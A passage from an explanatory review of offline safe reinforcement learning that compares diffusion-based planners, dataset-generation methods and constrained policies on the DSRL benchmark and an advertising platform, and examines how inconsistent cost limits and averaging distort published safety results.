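Lin and colleagues also ran TREBI for ten days on a commercial platform that bids for advertising slots. Each advertiser sets a target return on investment, which can change daily, and missing it counts as a violation. TREBI missed the target in 14.7 per cent of trajectories, each covering one advertiser's day, compared with 18.7 to 22.9 per cent for the four other methods. Total payments, which served as the reward, were 7.2 per cent higher than with BCQ-Lagrangian. These gains are useful in a real system, but the violation rate is still far from the zero that the formulation requires.

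### Separating the limit from the reward

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning*, object that TREBI handles reward and cost in the same way, by following gradients. Their Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planner (TCDP) samples from a product of two factors:

p_β(τ | C(τ) ≤ b) × exp(βR(τ)).

The first factor is the distribution of recorded trajectories that stay within the cost limit. The second, an *energy function*, gives more weight to trajectories with higher rewards. Their product is the same target as TREBI's q\*, so the two planners differ only in how they approximate it.

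TCDP gives the cost limit to the diffusion model as an input and uses *classifier-free guidance* to strengthen its effect. The model learns to denoise trajectories both with and without the limit, and during sampling, TCDP amplifies the difference between the two predictions. It needs a separate predictor only for the reward, and uses that predictor's gradient to steer the plan.

To train for many limits, Zhang and colleagues relabel the *cost-to-go*, the total cost from a given step onward. Their short paper does not give the exact rule, but the target suggests that a trajectory can serve as an example for every limit it satisfies. One with a cost of 3 could then be used for limits of 5 and 10. They also rescale rewards by rank among trajectories under the same limit, so a reward of 4 can rank high when the limit is 0, even if riskier trajectories earn 9. This lets them use one value of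 β for every limit, whereas TREBI also needs a suitable n. They report that on most tasks their method earns more reward than others while staying within the limit, but they give no figures.

#### The case against competing gradients

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026; not the Chen and colleagues who developed DTQL), in *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, divide the work in the same way and test the division in more detail. They argue that a cost limit excludes some trajectories altogether, while a reward ranks those that remain. A gradient suits a ranking, but a strict limit provides no slope to follow, because all plans within it are equally acceptable and all plans outside it are equally forbidden.

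TREBI computes a gradient from predicted cost, and it must predict that cost while the plan is still partly noise. Chen and colleagues found that such predictions had a low and unstable correlation with true cost on several tasks. A planner that relies on them may start reducing cost too late, or let the reward gradient dominate when the plan is already over the limit.

Their method, Safe Decoupled Guidance Diffusion (SDGD), follows the combined score

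(1 + w) s(τ, l) − w s(τ, no limit) + λ∇R(τ),

where s is the diffusion model's score and l is the cost limit. If the score without a limit slows the robot by 1 unit and the score with the limit slows it by 3, then w = 2 slows it by 3 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 7. The last term then adjusts the plan for reward.

#### Relabelling the reward

The reward gradient can still raise cost if the trajectories with the highest reward also have the highest cost. When training its reward predictor, SDGD therefore subtracts a penalty from the label of any trajectory that incurs any cost in its first few steps. These steps matter most because the robot executes them before it can replan. The penalty is large enough to put the trajectory's label below that of every trajectory with no cost in those steps. For rewards between 0 and 4 per step, 32-step plans and γ = 0.99, it must exceed about 110.

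Relabelling partly undoes the separation, since the reward predictor must now detect cost in noisy plans too. It also discourages early costs that the limit would allow. Chen and colleagues show that relabelling reduces the cost added by the reward gradient if avoiding early costs also tends to lower total cost. Their result is a first-order approximation and does not guarantee that the plan's cost stays within the limit.

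#### Tests of the division

Chen and colleagues tested SDGD on 38 tasks from DSRL, the standard benchmark, with a cost limit of 10. SDGD met the limit on 36 of them, while TREBI met it on fewer than half. To test the argument more directly, they swapped the roles, conditioning the model on the reward and taking the gradient from the cost. The swapped version exceeded the limit on all five tasks they tried, with costs 1.1 to 9.4 times the limit. SDGD's costs on those tasks were 0.03 to 0.63 times the limit.

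Reward still trades off against safety, however. The next table shows results on simulated driving for two strengths of the reward gradient, with costs given as multiples of the limit.

| Strength of the cost condition, w | Reward, λ = 0.01 | Cost, λ = 0.01 | Reward, λ = 0.08 | Cost, λ = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
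| 8 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.31 | 0.21 |

When the reward gradient was strong, a weak cost condition let the planner exceed the cost limit, and a very strong one sacrificed much of the reward. The division makes reward and cost easier to balance, but someone still has to choose w and λ.

#### Limits that change during an episode

One trained SDGD model stayed within cost limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks. Chen and colleagues then changed the limit within an episode, from 1 to 3 to 10. SDGD kept its cost below the current limit and earned more reward as the limit rose.

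This test only loosens the limit, which is easier than tightening it because a plan that satisfies a limit of 1 also satisfies a limit of 10. The limit would need to tighten if, for example, a road suddenly became icy. If it falls from 10 to 3 after the robot has incurred a cost of 5, no plan can meet it. Even if the new limit covers only future cost, a robot that was driving fast under the old limit may be unable to brake in time.

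Planning is also slow. SDGD makes 2.1 decisions per second on a professional graphics card, compared with 1.1 for TREBI. A robot moving at one metre per second would travel almost half a metre between SDGD's decisions.

### OASIS

Yao, Cen and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, avoid this delay by using the diffusion model before training instead of at run time. Instead of loosening the policy's tie to unsafe or overcautious data, OASIS generates a better dataset to stay close to:

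1. It trains a diffusion model to generate short sequences of states with a requested total reward and cost.
2. It starts from recorded states and requests low cost and high reward.
3. A second model infers the action between each pair of states, and two others estimate its reward and cost.
4. An ordinary safe offline method, BCQ-Lagrangian, trains a policy on the generated data.

Yao and colleagues tested this on tempting data, the kind that FAWAC-T was designed for. When BCQ-Lagrangian learned from the original data, its costs were 2.0 to 5.2 times the limit on all six tasks. With OASIS's data, it met the limit on all six but earned less reward on each. On a flying-drone task, the reward fell from 0.76 to 0.13. Data from a conditional variational autoencoder gave a safe policy on only one task, because that model's output depended little on the requested reward and cost.

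OASIS's final policy needs no denoising, but it is trained for a single cost limit, so a new limit requires new data and another round of training. Impossible transitions may also do more lasting harm in OASIS than in a planner. A planner can correct a bad plan at the next step, whereas OASIS would label an impossible transition with an action and a cost, and the critics would learn from it.

The paper's bound on excess cost, like LSPC's, depends on closeness to the unknown best safe policy. It assumes that some request makes the generated states resemble that policy's states. The proof also assumes that the learned policy's states lie between those in the data and those of the best safe policy, which removes the effect of small errors building up over time.

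### Limits stricter than the data

All four methods depend on recorded examples of low-cost behaviour. In TREBI's theory, any safe distribution diverges from the data by at least 6.9 nats if one trajectory in 1,000 is within the limit. If none is, the divergence is infinite and the problem has no solution. A model that takes the limit as an input will still produce a plan for a limit lower than any in its training data, but it has to extrapolate.

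Lin and colleagues saw the effect in simulated running and walking robots, where cost was speed. TREBI almost always met limits that were at least 60 per cent of the highest limit tested. At 20 or 40 per cent, there were tasks on which neither TREBI nor any other method tested met the limit even on average. Lin and colleagues suggest that the data had too few slow trajectories. In support of this explanation, TREBI did better at low limits on datasets with more slow trajectories.

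Short plans reduce the problem somewhat. TREBI planned only 32 steps ahead in 1,000-step episodes, and OASIS also generates short sequences, so a model can combine safe stretches from trajectories that were unsafe overall. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, giving more weight to the better trajectories in the dataset failed on tempting data, while generating new sequences worked. But Haroon and Fleming found, when they cloned policies from safe segments, that combining safe stretches does not always produce a safe trajectory. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that zero violations remain hard to achieve with imperfect data.

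## How the methods compare in tests

Researchers usually test safe offline methods on DSRL, a public collection of datasets and simulated tasks. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes it. Each method learns only from the recorded data. Researchers then run the trained policy in the simulator that produced the data and measure its reward and cost.

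### Tasks and data

DSRL has 38 tasks in three simulators:

- Safety-Gymnasium has 21. In 16 of them, a simple robot or a car heads for a goal, presses a button, pushes a box or drives in a circle without entering forbidden areas. In the other five, a walking, hopping or swimming robot must move fast without breaking a speed limit.
- Bullet-Safety-Gym has eight, in which a ball, a car, a drone or a four-legged robot runs or circles. Episodes are shorter than in Safety-Gymnasium.
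- MetaDrive has nine driving tasks, which combine three kinds of road with three levels of traffic. A car incurs a cost when it collides, leaves the road or speeds.

To collect data for the first two simulators, Liu and colleagues trained seven online safe-learning algorithms, including CPO, while gradually raising or lowering the cost limit. They pooled the trajectories and deleted many that had nearly the same total reward and cost as others. For the driving tasks, they used a rule-based driver and varied how aggressively it drove. Together, the datasets contain more than 75,000 trajectories, with 651 to 5,728 per task.

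The behaviour policy in DSRL is therefore a deliberate mixture of cautious and reckless driving, running and steering, like the warehouse records that combined a cautious policy with a hurried one. Deleting near-duplicates also gives unusual trajectories more weight than they had in the data the algorithms originally produced. A company's own records would probably be less varied than DSRL and contain fewer violations.

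### How DSRL scores a policy

If a policy earns a total reward R and incurs a total cost C in an episode, and the limit is l, its two scores are

normalised reward = (R − r_min)/(r_max − r_min), normalised cost = C/l.

Here r_min and r_max are the lowest and highest total rewards recorded for the task. A normalised cost of 1 means the total cost equals the limit. The totals are undiscounted, unlike those in most of the theory.

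A normalised reward of 1 may be impossible to reach within the limit, because r_max can come from a trajectory that exceeded it. At the warehouse junction, always cutting through the zone would score 1, while the best policy within the limit would score 1.5/4, or 0.375.

Liu and colleagues test each method at three cost limits: 20, 40 and 80 in Safety-Gymnasium, and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two simulators. Over 1,000 steps, a limit of 20 allows an average cost of 0.02 per step, which is stricter than the warehouse's 0.05. For each limit, they train the policy from three different random seeds and run each trained policy for 20 episodes. The published score is the average over all limits, seeds and episodes.

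Averaging scores over several cost limits can hide a violation. A policy whose cost is always 15 scores 1.5 at a limit of 10, 0.75 at 20 and 0.375 at 40. Its average is 0.875, so it counts as safe under DSRL even though it exceeds the strictest limit by 50%.

Liu and colleagues recommend comparing methods on safety first, then comparing reward only among the safe ones. A small difference in cost near the safety limit of 1 can therefore decide which method ranks higher. On one circling task, cloning the safe trajectories had a cost of 0.99 and counts as safe, while the Constrained Decision Transformer earned a third more reward but had a cost of 1.05 and counts as unsafe. The tables give no measure of spread, so chance could easily account for the difference in cost.

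### The simple baselines

The table summarises the full results of Liu and colleagues for five methods. The last three columns give normalised reward, then normalised cost.

| Method | Tasks within the limit (of 38) | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of all trajectories | 7 | 0.46, 3.03 | 0.64, 3.36 | 0.42, 2.06 |
| Clone of safe trajectories | 31 | 0.34, 0.75 | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.18, 0.58 |
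| Constrained Decision Transformer | 21 | 0.54, 1.06 | 0.68, 1.04 | 0.42, 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 8 | 0.50, 3.29 | 0.74, 3.11 | 0.54, 2.05 |
| Constraints Penalized Q-learning | 20 | 0.27, 2.79 | 0.33, 1.12 | −0.06, 0.06 |

Cloning the safe trajectories was by far the safest of these methods. It exceeded the limit on seven tasks in Liu and colleagues' table, although they write that it stayed within the limit on every task. The worst result was 3.38 times the limit, on a Safety-Gymnasium task in which a car circles. At a single limit, Haroon and Fleming found a similar failure rate of three tasks out of twenty.

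The Constrained Decision Transformer generates actions in sequence, given a requested total reward and total cost. It has no explicit penalty for leaving the behaviour policy. It earned more reward than safe cloning in all three simulators but exceeded the cost limit on 17 tasks, most of them navigation tasks in which luck plays a large part. Koirala and colleagues point out that a policy often cannot achieve the requested reward and cost together, which makes it hard to choose which values to request.

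BCQ-Lagrangian keeps its policy near the data and uses a multiplier to penalize estimated cost, but it was hardly safer than imitating the whole dataset. Constraints Penalized Q-learning was safe on all nine driving tasks, though it earned less reward there than the worst recorded trajectory. On a button-pressing task, its cost was 12.5 times the limit. Liu and colleagues attribute both extremes to errors in the cost estimates.

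#### Lucky trajectories

In the goal, button and push tasks, each episode starts with a random layout. Sometimes the robot has a clear path to its goal and earns a high reward at zero cost without avoiding any hazards. A filter on total cost keeps these trajectories, even though they don't show how to avoid a hazard. They can also mislead a method conditioned on high reward and low cost, because the robot's actions can't create a clear path.

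Task length also seems to matter. The circling tasks in Safety-Gymnasium and Bullet-Safety-Gym have nearly the same definition, but several methods are safe only in Bullet-Safety-Gym. For the car, safe cloning scored 0.84 there and 1.38 and 3.38 in the two Safety-Gymnasium versions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the longer episodes and shorter time steps in Safety-Gymnasium make training harder. This fits the theory that small differences between policies build up over many decisions, but the simulators also differ in other ways.

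### Results for the newer methods

#### WSAC

Wei and colleagues tested WSAC on four tasks with a cost limit of 40. WSAC aims to match a reference policy in both reward and cost. The next table lists reward first, then cost.

| Task | WSAC | Clone of safe trajectories | Constraints Penalized Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball circling | 0.75, 0.27 | 0.61, 0.49 | 0.62, 0.76 |
| Car circling | 0.68, 0.59 | 0.57, 0.65 | 0.67, 0.28 |
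| Pressing buttons | 0.13, 0.67 | 0.12, 0.69 | 0.43, 3.10 |
| Pushing a box | 0.07, 0.52 | 0.20, 1.35 | −0.01, 2.39 |
| Average | 0.41, 0.51 | 0.38, 0.80 | 0.43, 1.63 |

(The paper prints 0.36 as the average reward for Constraints Penalized Q-learning, but its four rewards average 0.43.)

WSAC was the only method in the comparison that stayed within the safety limit on all four tasks. On three of them, it earned 0.01 or 0.02 more reward than the best safe alternative. On the fourth, behavior cloning on all the data was also safe and earned a total reward of 0.13, almost twice as much as WSAC.

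When Wei and colleagues repeated the comparison at DSRL's three cost limits, WSAC averaged 0.39 for reward and 0.56 for cost, while safe cloning averaged 0.32 and 0.85. The whole gain came from the two circling tasks. On the pushing task, the Constrained Decision Transformer was safe and got three times WSAC's reward.

#### FISOR

Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR, which tries to avoid every violation, on 26 tasks. The limits were much stricter, at 10 in Safety-Gymnasium and 5 elsewhere. FISOR met them on all 26 tasks with the same settings, and on 20 it had the highest reward of any safe method in the comparison. Constraints Penalized Q-learning met the limit on 13 tasks, the Constrained Decision Transformer on eight, TREBI on five and BCQ-Lagrangian on none.

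This is strong evidence that FISOR keeps average cost low, but weaker evidence that it never violates the constraint. The printed cost is 0.00 on only seven tasks. On the harder version of the task where a car pushes a box, the score of 0.89 means an average cost of 8.9 per episode. Even the zero-cost results cover only 60 episodes each. A policy that violated the constraint in one episode out of 100, on average, would complete 60 episodes without a violation 55 per cent of the time.

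Zheng and colleagues compared FISOR with behavior cloning on all the data, but not with behavior cloning on only the safe trajectories, which was the safest baseline in the original DSRL tests.

#### LSPC

Koirala and colleagues included that baseline when they tested LSPC on 28 tasks at DSRL's three limits. The table lists reward first, then cost. LSPC-S samples cautious actions from the latent model, and LSPC-O optimizes for reward within a bounded part of that model.

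| Simulator | Clone of safe trajectories | FISOR | LSPC-S | LSPC-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive (9 tasks) | 0.18, 0.58 | 0.36, 0.08 | 0.67, 0.17 | 0.72, 0.29 |
| Safety-Gymnasium (11 tasks) | 0.38, 0.51 | 0.30, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.27 |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym (8 tasks) | 0.52, 0.82 | 0.39, 0.03 | 0.32, 0.04 | 0.54, 0.20 |

LSPC-O met the cost limit on all 28 tasks, and safe cloning met it on 24. In the driving simulator, LSPC-O earned four times as much reward as safe cloning. In the other two simulators, its average reward was only 0.02 higher than safe cloning's, but its cost was much lower. FISOR earned less reward than safe cloning in both of those simulators.

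Discarding whole trajectories can waste useful data, as Xu and colleagues warned, and it may waste the most in the driving tasks. Safety and reward also conflict less in some of these tasks. On the three medium-difficulty roads, LSPC-O had a lower cost than the cautious LSPC-S, presumably because a car that crashes or leaves the road also stops earning reward.

In other tests too, LSPC-S was not always the safer policy. On a walking robot with a speed limit, LSPC-S reached 1.28 times the limit, while LSPC-O reached 0.02 times the limit.

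The 28 tasks exclude ten of DSRL's 38, including three on which every baseline that Liu and colleagues tested exceeded the limit. FISOR's 26 tasks exclude the same ten. Chen and colleagues tested the planner SDGD on all 38.

### The same baseline in three papers

A policy cloned from all the data does not use the cost limit, so its behaviour should not depend on the chosen limit. The table compares its published scores on the task where a ball circles inside a marked zone. The last column shows each normalised cost converted back into an average cost per episode.

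| Cost limit | Normalised reward | Normalised cost | Cost per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (Zheng and colleagues) | 0.72 | 10.02 | 50 |
| 10, 20 and 40, averaged (Liu and colleagues) | 0.74 | 4.71 | 81 |
| 40 (Wei and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.95 | 38 |

The same method on the same task is ten times over the limit in one paper and safe in another. This is mostly because the papers set different limits, but the costs themselves also differ by a factor of two. Training length may be one reason for this, since Wei and colleagues stopped after 30,000 updates, whereas Liu and colleagues used at least 100,000. The cost of 81 is also surprisingly high, since the highest cost of any trajectory in the dataset was about 80.

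A method can look more reliable under one limit than under another. On the 26 tasks that Zheng and colleagues used, the Constrained Decision Transformer met DSRL's looser limits on 16 but the stricter ones on only 8.

The different cost limits also make similar scores misleading. In driving, FISOR's average cost is 0.25 in its own paper and LSPC-O's is 0.29 in Koirala and colleagues' paper, but these scores correspond to costs of about 1.3 and 5 per episode. With the same policies, LSPC-O would exceed FISOR's stricter limits on about half of the 26 shared tasks. That would not be a fair test of LSPC, because a user who wanted a lower cost could narrow its latent box. Ranking the methods fairly requires testing them under a common limit.

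Koirala and colleagues appear to have reused the original paper's results for FISOR, since the rewards match on all 26 shared tasks, and rescaled the costs to DSRL's limits. The rescaled costs are as expected for most of the driving and Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, but for the six navigation tasks they are about half as large as they should be, as if the original limit had been 5 instead of 10. FISOR is safe on these tasks either way, but its margin looks twice as wide.

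The results also depend on which tasks are included. The main text of Liu and colleagues' DSRL paper shows three of the nine driving tasks, on which safe cloning has an average cost of 1.20 and so looks unsafe. Its average across all nine is 0.58. One task with a cost of 3.25 accounts for most of the difference.

Other papers use different combinations. LSPC-O has a perfect record on 28 tasks and Safe Diffusion Q-learning has one on 12, but readers can't tell from these records which method is safer unless the tasks and limits match.

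### Whether closeness produces the safety

The two behavior-cloning baselines in DSRL give the clearest test of how the reference policy affects safety. They use the same algorithm, without a cost critic, and each tries to match its reference as closely as it can. One imitates all the trajectories and the other only the safe ones. Using only the safe trajectories raised the number of tasks within the cost limit from seven to 31, so staying close to the reference preserved whatever level of safety it had.

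The results for BCQ-Lagrangian support the same conclusion. The method stays close to the mixed data and learns to reduce cost using a cost critic and a Lagrange multiplier. These did not reliably make up for an unsafe reference, and the method met the cost limit on only eight tasks.

#### Changing the data

Liu and colleagues also tested the same algorithms on altered datasets. In one test, they made the data "tempting" by deleting high-reward trajectories from the lower half of the cost range. Policies trained on the remaining data usually had higher costs in Bullet-Safety-Gym. Deleting high-reward trajectories from the upper half of the cost range instead tended to make the policies safer.

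More data generally lowered cost. BCQ-Lagrangian and Constraints Penalized Q-learning were especially sensitive to dataset size, while the Constrained Decision Transformer performed well with sparse data.

In a third test, Liu and colleagues imitated misleading records by relabelling up to 10 per cent of the high-cost trajectories as low-cost and high-reward. In Safety-Gymnasium, the cost of Constraints Penalized Q-learning rose sharply and its reward fell. Such errors are a particular danger for safe cloning, which uses the labels to choose its reference. If half of the trajectories are costly and a tenth of those are falsely labelled as safe, about 9 per cent of the trajectories labelled safe are unsafe.

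#### Changing the strength of the constraint

Tests that vary the constraint's strength give mixed results, as expected if its effect depends on the reference. In LSPC, loosening the bound around a mostly safe latent model raised the safety cost. EpiFlow's reference also imitated safety violations, and constraining the policy more strongly to it raised the safety cost slightly.

Wei and colleagues varied the reference policy in a small problem with a cost limit of 0.1, collecting data with different mixtures of an optimal policy and a random one. WSAC produced a safe policy even when the mixture was unsafe, so closeness to the mixture cannot explain its safety. Accurate cost estimates seem to have mattered more, because WSAC became unsafe without the term that keeps its critics consistent with the data. It performed about equally well across the weights they tried for that term and for the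 cost penalty.

In the larger tasks, the practical version of WSAC also deliberately makes the cost critic overestimate costs, with a setting between 28 and 32 depending on the task. The paper does not report results without this overestimate. WSAC's low costs on DSRL could therefore result as much from this safety margin as from the comparison with recorded behaviour.

FISOR likewise relies on its hazard critic and diffusion policy as well as on closeness to the data. Zheng and colleagues also found that lowering the cost limit for methods that constrain expected cost sometimes increased the final cost. Tightening the limit after a violation may therefore make such a policy less safe.

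### Evidence from outside simulators

DSRL tests a policy under ideal conditions. It scores the policy in the same simulator that produced the data, so friction, sensors and other drivers behave exactly as they did in the records. Every step has a correct cost label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark covers only three simulated environments and encourage others to contribute real-world data. They also say better tests should include changing environments and adversarial attacks.

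Researchers also use simulators to choose settings, which a user with only offline data could not do in the same way. Wei and colleagues used slightly different weights for different tasks, and Koirala and colleagues adjusted the width of LSPC's latent box. Zheng and colleagues relied less on such tuning, using the same settings for all 26 tasks.

The clearest test in a working system is Lin and colleagues' trial of TREBI on an advertising platform, where TREBI missed advertisers' targets less often than the other methods. A missed target costs money but injures nobody, and the platform could measure misses daily. A warehouse robot would also have to handle worn brakes, unfamiliar obstacles and people who react to it, and the DSRL scores don't measure how a policy handles those.
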